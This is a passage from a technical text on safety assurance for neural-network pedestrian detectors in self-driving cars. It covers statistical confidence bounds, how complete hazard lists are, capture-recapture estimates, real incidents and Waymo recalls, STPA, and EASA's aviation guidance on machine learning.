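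Its three-sensor example, which fails about once in 90,000 encounters if the misses are independent, shows how much this can matter. Now suppose that 1% of encounters take place in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians. Even if the misses are independent within the rain, the probability that at least two sensors fail there is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If the sensors miss less in dry weather, so that each sensor's average miss rate stays the same, the system now fails about once in 13,000 encounters, seven times as often as before.

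Mitigations can share causes of failure too. If a team trains its detector and its monitor on the same artificial fog, both may fail in real fog. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an attack on both the detector and DINO could get past their monitor. Wrong labels can cause errors in the detector, the monitor and the test at once. An assurance case should list the data, sensors and assumptions that each mitigation depends on, so a reviewer can see where they overlap.

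### What a test without misses proves

Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p, and it finds all the pedestrians in n independent trials. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. A test with 300 pedestrians and no misses supports a miss rate below about 1%, and one with 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. If the detector misses one pedestrian, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

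The bound differs from an estimate of the average. In the three-sensor example, one sensor had no misses in 1,000 encounters. Its estimated miss rate was about 0.1%, while the 95% upper bound from the same data is 0.3%. Either figure can be useful, but a team should not present 0.1% as a limit demonstrated with 95% confidence.

Video frames usually break the assumption of independent trials. Suppose a test contains 3,000 frames showing 100 pedestrians for 30 frames each. A detector that finds somebody in one frame will probably find the same person a tenth of a second later. If m is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between them, a rough estimate of the effective number of trials is

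n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 111 independent trials, so the upper bound is 2.7% instead of 0.1%. The effective number of trials may be even lower if all 100 people walked down the same street on the same evening.

Correlated errors also make consecutive misses more likely. If a detector missed a stopped car in 10% of frames independently, the chance of missing it in a given run of 14 frames would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if one stopped car in a thousand has a shape that the detector never recognises, the chance is at least one in a thousand. Teams should therefore count whole encounters, such as one pedestrian crossing in front of the car, and record whether the detector found the person early enough for the car to stop.

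Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a detector passes by chance, even with new test data each time. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no misses on 299 pedestrians. If the team retrains and retests it ten times without lowering that miss rate, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%. The assurance case should therefore report the failed attempts as well.

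### Combining the evidence into one claim

No single result in the earlier experiments could show that a pedestrian detector is safe. Burton's framework from 2022 uses four categories of evidence that support each other. They might look like this for people in reflective clothing at night:

| Category | Example | Contribution to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining failure rate | No misses among 299 independently recorded pedestrians | Estimates how often the detector still fails |
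| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Tests of the same people with and without reflective strips | Shows whether a known weakness is still there |
| Effectiveness of design-time measures | Comparison of networks trained with and without 5,000 new images | Shows whether the new data made the difference |
| Effectiveness of measures in operation | Share of the remaining misses that a monitor flags in time | Shows how far the car can limit the consequences |

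The failure rate is the most direct evidence, but it comes from a limited sample. The tests of specific weaknesses help engineers judge whether the result is likely to hold beyond that sample. Comparing the two networks gives a reason for the improvement, which makes it less likely that the improvement was due to luck. The monitor matters because some misses will remain.

In the assurance case, engineers link each requirement for the detector to the weaknesses that could violate it, and attach the evidence for each measure. They also have to state their assumptions, for example that the test streets are representative of the ODD. If a measure is ineffective, the team can test it in combination with another or try a different one.

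Combining numbers requires care. If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians and the monitor flags a share q of those misses, the share of pedestrians who are missed without a warning is

p × (1 − q).

If a detector misses 1% of people and a monitor flags 80% of those misses, 0.2% of people go undetected without a warning. But the monitor's rate has to be measured on the relevant misses. Suppose the detector misses 60% of people in reflective clothing and the monitor flags only 10% of those misses. Then 54% of people in reflective clothing go undetected without a warning, a risk the overall averages would hide.

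Other evidence, such as an expert's review of the labels or an explanation of an error, does not come as a number. Engineers have no agreed formula for combining it with a measured failure rate. Reviewers have to judge whether it makes that rate more believable, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

### What fleet crash rates can show

Crash statistics are a useful check on the safety argument for the whole vehicle because they measure what ultimately matters. The strongest published results come from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. In a follow-up covering 56.7 million miles and 11 groups of crash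 types, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance systems. By the end of 2025, Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver.

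These are large effects, and two different kinds of data support them. But the comparisons depend on finding human drivers who drive on similar roads and on correcting for minor crashes that people never report. The results also apply to one company's system in the places where it operates, and they provide little evidence about a car with a single camera.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. The mix alone cannot show whether driving became safer. If a fleet reduces its total crashes from 100 to 20 per million miles and its rear-end crashes from 30 to 10, rear-end crashes rise from 30% to 50% of the total even though they have become rarer.

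None of these studies can isolate the effect of a particular mitigation. Waymo's cars combine several types of sensor with detailed maps and their own driving policy, any of which could prevent a crash after a detection error. If nobody attacked the cars, a useless defence against adversarial patches would not affect the crash rate.

Measuring the effect of one mitigation on the road would require two fleets that differ only in that mitigation. If the mitigation prevented 5% of crashes, each fleet would need about 6,000 crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a related "approval trap", in which a manufacturer builds the car first and then needs a large fleet and many years of driving to show that it is reasonably safe. Evidence for individual mitigations therefore has to come mainly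 from component tests and simulations done before the cars are on the road.

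## Checking a list for missing concerns

A team can mitigate every concern on its list and still release a dangerous pedestrian detector because the list left one out. How people compiled a list gives a first idea of where its gaps may be.

### How the lists came about

| Method | Examples | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert discussion | Willers and colleagues; Abrecht and colleagues | Problems outside the experts' own work |
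| Literature review | Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 | Problems that nobody has published |
| Clause-by-clause reading of a standard | Salay and colleagues, 2017 | Problems that ordinary software does not have |
| Committee consensus | ISO/PAS 8800; ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Recent or disputed problems |

Willers and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at nine concerns. Abrecht and colleagues attribute their revision to discussions among safety experts and feedback from engineers. They know which problems cause trouble in real projects, but they may overlook problems that another department handles. This could be why neither Bosch list has a separate entry for poisoned training data or faulty training software.

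Schnitzer and colleagues based their list of 24 AI hazards on a literature review that covered several industries and work in security and ethics, so the list includes poisoning and privacy. They still call it an initial list. They shaped it around the needs of one power-grid project and expect other projects to reveal more hazards.

Reading a standard clause by clause is a good way to find safeguards that no longer work. But ISO 26262 was written for ordinary code, which has no labels or training images, so someone who follows only its clauses could easily overlook wrong labels. A committee brings together people from many companies, but they have to agree on the wording, which takes time and favours broad entries.

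### What the growth from nine to fourteen shows

The Bosch list grew from nine concerns to fourteen in four years, but fewer concerns were missing than this suggests, because three of the additional entries came from dividing SC-1. The 2020 list was still incomplete, because it had no entry for model building or misalignment.

Salay and Czarnecki had already raised the choice of loss function in 2018, but the Bosch engineers treated training as a black box. The gap on model building therefore came from their choice of scope.

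The 2024 list also has limits of this kind. It covers perception networks that have no memory of earlier inputs and do not influence what they see next. Abrecht and colleagues note that end-to-end driving systems bring further challenges. A carmaker that replaces its pedestrian detector with a network that steers the car has to look for new concerns, even if nobody has found a gap in the fourteen concerns on the list.

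### Why nobody can prove that a list is complete

Proving that a list of concerns is complete would require a full account of what can go wrong on the road. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world.

A team could make its list complete by using very broad entries. Almost any detector error involves the data, the network, its evaluation or the description of the world, but a list of these four categories would not help anyone decide what to check. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* finds a similar difference in hazard analysis, where completeness may be fairly easy to justify for broad categories of accident but is harder to justify for the details. An analyst might list cold as a physical hazard because people can touch cold surfaces, but forget that cold can also affect the car's computer.

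Testing cannot reveal every missing concern either. Under ISO 21448, developers repeatedly find triggering conditions and deal with them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this may become too expensive if the conditions have a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose a car can meet 100,000 rare conditions, each once every 100 million kilometres. It then meets one of them every 1,000 kilometres. A team that finds and fixes 1,000 of these conditions has removed only 1% of the encounters.

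A list of concerns is more manageable than a list of triggering conditions because one concern, such as insufficient coverage, can account for thousands of conditions. However, the concern does not identify those conditions. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring cars on the road.

### Checking each stage of the life cycle

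A team can at least check that its list covers every stage from planning to maintenance. Schnitzer and colleagues list 24 AI hazards, some of which belong to more than one stage. Seven belong to scoping, eleven to data, nine to modelling, six to evaluation and deployment, and seven to monitoring and maintenance.

Only three hazards first arise after modelling, although these numbers look balanced. The three are operational data issues, data drift and concept drift, and none of them is about an update that fails to fix a problem or causes a new one. A more reliable check is to write down what people do at each stage, such as retraining the network, approving it and sending it to the cars, and then look for an entry on how each activity could go wrong.

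### Estimating how many concerns are missing

Agreement between independent lists is another kind of evidence, and biologists have a way of putting a number on it. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch and tag n₁ fish, release them and later catch n₂. If n₁₂ of the second catch have tags, the total N is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this "capture-recapture" method and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the version with two inspectors, which most resembles a comparison of two lists. This version needs only the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found.

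As an illustration, suppose two teams write lists of 14 and 9 concerns for the pedestrian detector, and 7 concerns match. The estimate is

14 × 9 / 7 = 18.

The two lists together contain 14 + 9 − 7 = 16 different concerns, and the estimated total is about 18, so about two are missing from both lists. This estimate is sensitive to how strictly the entries are matched. With only five matches instead of seven, it rises to about 25, and about seven concerns are missing.

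The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every concern is equally easy to find. Shared authors and citations break the first assumption. If the second team copied three of its seven matching entries from the first list, it found only six concerns by itself, four of which match. The estimate is then 14 × 6 / 4 = 21 instead of 18. Counting copied entries as matches therefore makes the estimate too low.

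The two Bosch lists are an extreme case. All nine of the 2020 concerns have a counterpart in the 2024 list, so the formula gives 14 × 9 / 9 = 14, which suggests that nothing is missing. This result only reflects that the 2024 list is a revision of the 2020 list.

Other pairs of lists are also connected. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the 2020 Bosch paper for eight of their 24 hazards and a draft of TR 5469 for seven. For 13 of the 24, they cite at least one of these two works or a survey co-written by one of the Bosch engineers. Abrecht and colleagues report that the concept of safety concerns inspired ISO/PAS 8800.

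The second assumption fails too, because almost everybody who works on DNNs knows about brittleness, so it appears on most lists, while an obscure problem may appear on none. This also makes the estimate too low. Differences in scope make it too high, because an entry on privacy cannot match anything in a list that covers only safety.

No calculation can fully correct for this, because concerns that every list missed do not appear in the data. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on counting patients, notes that assumptions about how sources depend on each other generally cannot be verified from the data. It uses an additional, representative sample to calibrate the others. A safety team could imitate this by asking a few engineers who have not read any of the lists to write their own. Their list would depend less on the Bosch papers,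 though it would not be a random sample of all concerns.

### Testing the lists against Tempe and San Francisco

A reviewer can test a list against real incidents without relying on other lists. For each incident, the reviewer checks which entry, if any, would have covered the cause before the incident happened.

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

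If a DNN produced the classifications, brittleness would cover the changes between them, at least in the 2024 Bosch list, which includes unstable outputs over time. The system made no allowance for people away from crosswalks, which fits the concern about misalignment of intention and specification. But discarding the record was a decision about how to track objects, and neither Bosch list has an entry for that. Although tracking can compensate for errors in single frames, it made them worse in Tempe.

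The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The closest entries are the AI hazard "inappropriate degree of automation" and the heading on automation in TR 5469. The Bosch lists have nothing similar.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

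The entry "Rare cases in the long tail" covers the misjudged crash, but it is broad enough to cover almost any unusual accident. The more useful question was whether the car should move at all when it did not know where the pedestrian was. None of the 14 concerns or 24 AI hazards is about behaviour after a crash.

### Testing them against robotaxi recalls

Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026 provide more cases. Two in 2024 followed collisions in Phoenix. In one, the software wrongly predicted how a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle would move. In the other, a car hit a telephone pole that the software had given a low damage score. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars whose older software could cause them to hit chains and gates.

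In several later failures, the car had apparently noticed the danger. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The report mentions features that keep the cars from delaying priority vehicles, including school buses, so one driving rule may have overridden another. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down but drove on.

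Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. It attributes the defect to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo responded by issuing a new recall and taking its cars off freeways. A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

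| Recall | Nearest entry in the 2024 Bosch list | What that entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Towed truck, 2024 | Rare cases in the long tail | Predicting movement after a correct detection |
| Telephone pole, 2024 | Idiosyncrasies of model building, if training set the score | A badly chosen value in ordinary code |
| Chains and gates, 2025 | Insufficient coverage, if the car did not recognise them | A decision to drive on after recognising one |
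| School buses, 2025 | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Conflicts between driving rules |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Misalignment | The right response to a detected danger |
| Freeway construction and closed lanes, 2026 | Insufficient coverage, if the car did not recognise the closure | Priorities among several hazards |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Insufficient coverage, if the car misread the signal | The legal duty to stay stopped |

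Each recall has a plausible entry in the Bosch list, but that entry may not cover an important part of the problem. This is partly because the list covers perception, and many of these errors involve decisions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) names four demands that human drivers used to handle: coping with an open world, enforcing the car's own operating limits, fitting into an improvised social setting, and obeying external constraints such as the law. The Bosch list covers the open world in detail, but a manufacturer needs another source for the other three.

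The recalls also give a good reason to list ineffective updates as a separate concern, which neither Bosch list does. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded five more incidents after the software updates. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened a query into that remedy. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the new software was fully in place. That majority alone does not show that the update made no difference, because the later period is nearly a year long.

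This test is lenient because the reviewer already knows what happened, and "misalignment" can describe almost any failure in hindsight. In a stricter version, engineers would write tests using only the list and the car's ODD, and the reviewer would check whether any test resembles the incident. Public reports also contain few technical details. The cause field is blank in both of Waymo's recall reports from spring and summer 2026, so nobody outside the company can determine what role a DNN played.

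### Starting from what the car does

Engineers can find some of these problems by starting with the car's behaviour instead of a list. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, begins with the accidents that engineers want to prevent. They diagram everything that controls the car, including the commands and the feedback. They then ask how each command could be unsafe and why the controller might give it.

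| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The car does not stop before deep water |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car sets off before the school bus has retracted its stop arm |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes because the detector loses a pedestrian for a few frames |

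The first three examples come from the incidents, and none of them requires the engineer to know whether the car contains a DNN. In the fourth, STPA can show that losing a pedestrian for a few frames is dangerous, but the engineer still needs the concern list to learn that DNNs are prone to unstable outputs and that the problem may not show up in the test data.

Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, also start from behaviour, looking for departures from what the car should do in selected scenarios. Many malfunctions can lead to the same visible departure, such as not braking, so engineers examine fewer cases than if they went through the malfunctions one by one. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) connects the two directions for AI-based driving. It concentrates on the ISO 21448 steps where engineers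 evaluate hazards and then identify insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

There is little evidence on which approach finds more. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a forward collision avoidance system. In FMEA, analysts consider how each part of a system could fail. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. These results support using more than one method, but they don't measure what STPA would add to the Bosch list, because FMEA is not a list of DNN concerns.

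### Adding concerns after release

A list needs an owner who can add to it. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend adding any newly discovered concern. They also propose searching for unknown conditions that weaken the network, not only testing the known ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* bases its argument for completeness on continuous review by suitable people, during design and at fixed points after release. A new sensor, city or type of network would be a sensible reason for an extra review.

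Statistics can help engineers notice unpredictable problems, although Willers and colleagues hold that engineers can find these only "by chance". *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) looks for more anomalies than chance would explain. At a significance level of 5%, about 50 of 1,000 ordinary scenes should look unusual by chance. If 120 do, the method attributes the excess to a triggering condition that the engineers' model lacks. Someone then has to identify the condition and check whether an existing concern explains it.

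The rate at which incidents lead to new entries is also informative. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing estimation, a method for judging how much a sample has not yet shown, to machine learning. In its simplest form, the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen category is about

(number of categories seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose a manufacturer has assigned each of 40 incidents to one main concern, and six concerns have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next incident involves a concern that no earlier incident did is about 6 / 40 = 15%. Some unseen concerns may already be on the list, so the chance of needing a new entry may be lower. The estimate assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, so the team should start a new count when the car moves to another city or receives a different kind of network.

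## Cross-checking against aviation guidance on machine learning

A team can also look for gaps in its list by comparing it with guidance from another industry. In aviation, much of that guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, describes what applicants can expect to be asked to show. It sets numbered objectives rather than listing what can go wrong.

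The aviation guidance centres on learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence that a team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements, generalise well enough to new data and be robust.

The second issue covers two levels of AI. Level 1 assists a person, while Level 2 can act by itself as long as a person oversees it and can override it at any time. A pedestrian detector would be close to Level 2 in a car with an attentive driver, but would belong to Level 3 in a driverless car. The second issue does not cover Level 3 or networks that keep learning in operation.

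### The W-shaped process

EASA adapts the V-model by adding a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the pedestrian detector, the main steps would be:

1. Requirements: The team defines the ODD through parameters such as distance, rain and brightness, each with a range. It also writes requirements for the data, including their origin, labels and completeness.
2. Data management: The team collects, labels and prepares the images, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and checks them against the data requirements.
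3. Training: Before training, the team records its choices, such as the loss function and how it relates to the performance metrics. Afterwards it documents the result and shows that it can reproduce the training.
4. Verification of the trained model: The team measures performance on the test set. It also tests small disturbances, bad weather, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial inputs.
5. Implementation: Engineers convert the model into a form that runs on the car's computer.
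6. Verification of the inference model, the version that runs in operation: The team repeats the tests on this version and then tests it together with the real sensors.

Finally, the team checks its own verification work. For example, it has to confirm that the performance tests covered every combination of two ODD parameters. With ten parameters of five ranges each, there are almost 10 million combinations of all ten but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations of two. Reflective clothing at night is one such pair, so the tests would have to include it if clothing were a parameter. They could still miss a failure that also requires a wet road.

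### What a generalisation bound guarantees

EASA developed part of this approach with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that works on autonomous flight. EASA credits the W-shaped process to their first joint project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN, 2020). One of the use cases in the concept paper is Daedalean's camera system for guiding aircraft to a runway. The second project developed learning assurance further. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), now includes an appendix on whether graphics processors can meet the rules for aircraft hardware. Daedalean also describes a 2022 study with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that used flight tests and examined whether the W-shaped process could also satisfy the FAA.

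The first report proposed checking whether a dataset is representative by building a function that estimates the probability that a set of images comes from the intended conditions. The function should give a high value to recordings from the intended city and a low value to recordings from a ski resort, for example. The images need no labels, so this check takes fairly little effort.

The most mathematical objective requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap G is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. A bound has the form

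P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest tolerable gap and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. One classic bound is

G < √{[d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N},

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit.

If a network has a VC dimension of 10 million and is trained on 100 million images, the bound is about 0.55 at δ = 0.05. A network with a 1% training error is then only guaranteed an error below 56% on the road. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take more than a trillion images. These figures are illustrative, but they fit the finding in EASA's first CoDANN report that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the amount of data is unreasonably large.

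For now, applicants can calculate a bound from a large test set instead, which avoids the dependence on the model's complexity. For n independent test examples, a standard inequality limits the gap between test error and real error to

√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million examples. When errors are rare, this inequality requires more examples than necessary, since 10,000 examples without a miss would support a miss rate below 0.03%.

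Both kinds of bound assume that the data come from the same distribution as the images the vehicle captures on the road, so neither gives any assurance about people in reflective clothing if the team never recorded any.

### The statement of concerns and the draft standard

The closest aviation counterpart to the automotive lists is *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published through a joint committee as AIR6988 and ER-022. It is a gap analysis of existing standards, so its method resembles the early analyses of ISO 26262 more than the Bosch lists.

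Three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace summarise its main concerns. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they are:

- Existing assurance methods do not suit specifications made of data.
- Development from data makes requirements hard to capture and trace.
- Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour.
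- Engineers have more trouble predicting and detecting unintended behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to explain what the system does.
- Conventional systems have to cope with the uncertainty of a trained component.

Only the entry on training data is clearly a cause of wrong outputs. Most of the others are assurance deficits, which makes sense in a document about what existing standards cannot assess. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of test coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests have exercised. Every image exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage yet provide almost no assurance.

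The committee then began a standard on developing such systems, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It uses the same W-shaped development process and concept of learning assurance as EASA. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits its first issue to supervised learning that ends before release, and excludes information security and human factors.

The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". For a pedestrian detector, this is true only if the thresholds come from the hazard analysis that the draft still requires for the whole system.

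The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 and supporting reports, including one on use cases, planned for mid-2027.

EASA's rules are unfinished too. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, which set out general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and a second proposal for individual areas of aviation was still to come. In June, EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. The objectives in the second issue are therefore guidance that may still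 change.

### The fourteen concerns beside EASA's objectives

The table compares the fourteen concerns of Abrecht and colleagues with the learning-assurance part of the concept paper. The codes are those of EASA.

| Concern | Match | Nearest objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Partial | Define the ODD parameters and have experts review them (DA-03, DA-07) |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Yes | Check that the data are complete and representative (DM-07, DM-08) |
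| Distributional shift over time | Partial | Write requirements for monitoring the ODD and performance in operation (DA-02) |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Yes | Keep the test set independent (DA-04, DM-06) |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Yes | Check labels against the data requirements (DM-02) |
| Susceptibility to data biases | Yes | Find and remove unwanted bias (DM-07) |
| Domain mismatch | Yes | Look for errors from different cameras; test with the real sensors (DM-07, IMP-11) |
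| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Yes | Record design choices; test whether training is stable (LM-02, LM-11) |
| Uncertainty quantification | None | No objective for calibrated confidence |
| Brittleness | Yes | Test stability and robustness (LM-12, LM-13) |
| Incomprehensibility | Yes | Choose a model with suitable explainability; meet separate objectives for explaining it (LM-02, EXP series) |
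| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Yes | Validate the requirements and test the model against them (DA-07, LM-10) |
| Safety-agnostic evaluation | Yes | Feed test results back into the safety assessment (LM-09) |
| Rare cases in the long tail | Partial | Test edge and corner cases that the team has identified (LM-12, LM-13) |

Ten concerns have a matching objective, three have a partial match and one has none. A match means only that an objective addresses the concern, not that meeting the objective would resolve it.

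Misalignment is the most interesting row because none of the other lists in the earlier comparison fully covered it. Aviation engineers already trace each requirement from the aircraft down to its parts, so this concern fits their normal work. The partial matches all involve conditions that are unforeseen or change later. EASA acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

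The agreement is not fully independent evidence that the fourteen concerns are the right ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind ED-324 drew on AMLAS, the method used for SMIRK's safety case, and on UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles.

### What aviation requires beyond the Bosch lists

#### Tracing requirements and data

Like ISO/PAS 8800, EASA requires applicants to link requirements to data. It also requires them to trace the data from their origin through every processing step, to be able to reproduce each step, and to keep the datasets and the tools that transformed them under version control.

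Teams often create new requirements during development, and EASA's objectives also oblige them to pass these up to the people responsible for the system's safety. Suppose the machine-learning team shrinks every image to a quarter of its width and height to save computing time. With the camera from the earlier example, a person 80 metres away is then about 11 pixels tall instead of 43. The machine-learning team may see only a small drop in its average score, but a safety engineer who knows the stopping distance can judge whether 11 pixels are enough.

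#### Comparing the deployed model with the trained one

A network rarely runs in a vehicle exactly as it ran during training. Engineers remove parts that only training needs, convert the file to another format and may switch to simpler arithmetic. EASA requires them to identify each change, set tolerances for differences in the output and verify that the model has kept its properties. They must assess any change that can affect behaviour, such as pruning (removing parts of the network), as part of training.

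Small differences can matter near a threshold. SMIRK reports a pedestrian only if the confidence is above 0.448. If a conversion lowered one person's score from 0.450 to 0.446, SMIRK would no longer report that person, while the average over thousands of images might not change. Engineers should therefore compare the original and converted models image by image. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to make this comparison after integrating the software and hardware, because checking them separately is not enough.

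A team that uses a Bosch list should add an entry for such differences.

#### Reusing somebody else's model

Developers often start from a network that another organisation has trained. EASA requires them to compare the network's original task and ODD with the new ones, check its documentation and deactivate functions they do not need. A carmaker might, for example, buy a detector that recognises 80 kinds of object and use it only for people. The Bosch lists would cover the resulting mismatch in the data, but not missing documentation or the 79 unused functions.

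### Objectives and concerns need each other

An objective sets out what an applicant must show, while a concern names something that may be wrong. Leakage shows why a team benefits from having both. For safety-related uses, EASA explains that independence means the test set shares no data point with the training and validation sets. Two video frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are different data points, so a team could put one in the training set and the other in the test set and still meet the literal wording. Someone who has read the concern about leakage would know that the frames are nearly identical and that the test score will be too high. But the concern alone does not require anyone to produce evidence that the sets are separate.

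Objectives make missing evidence easy to notice because an assessor can go through them one by one and ask for the document or test result for each. Objectives also cover routine work, such as version control, that nobody would think to list as a danger.

A team can meet one of EASA's objectives without making the detector safe. For example, the objective on generalisation asks for a quantifiable bound, which a bound of 0.55 would satisfy. EASA also leaves applicants to set the acceptable levels for robustness and stability. Most objectives are therefore not yet verifiable requirements in the sense used for the pedestrian detector, because the team still has to add a threshold and justify it.

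Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related FAA concern that the draft standard, ED-324, emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The FAA instead wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output and the sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. This would partly fill the gap on uncertainty in EASA's objectives, and it resembles Rueß and Burton's preference for evidence about the finished product.

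A car team could organise its evidence by objective and use the safety concerns to challenge that evidence. For each objective, a reviewer would ask how the detector could still miss a woman in a reflective jacket after the team had met the objective.

### Narrower tasks and a stronger regulator

The aviation examples involve easier problems than detecting pedestrians in a city. The first neural network that Collins Aerospace took through the FAA's process for novel equipment recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so engineers can presumably compute the right answer for any test input. Nobody has such a calculation for detecting pedestrians. Daedalean's landing system is a closer comparison because it uses a camera, but runways are large, stay in one place and appear on maps.

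Regulators also limit how much depends on the network. Aviation assurance levels start at A, for the most critical parts, and go down from there. EASA will initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and the first issue of ED-324 also goes no higher than level C. Applicants cannot avoid this limit by adding backups around the network and assigning it a lower level. A missed pedestrian can be fatal, so a comparable function in an aircraft would probably be at level A or B. Aviation therefore has no approved example showing that these objectives are sufficient for a risk as serious as missing a pedestrian.

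The objectives also rely on an authority that can refuse approval before an aircraft flies. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes after release, as in Waymo's recalls. If a carmaker adopted the objectives voluntarily, its own staff would decide whether a bound of 0.55 was good enough, unless the carmaker gave an independent assessor the power to stop the release.

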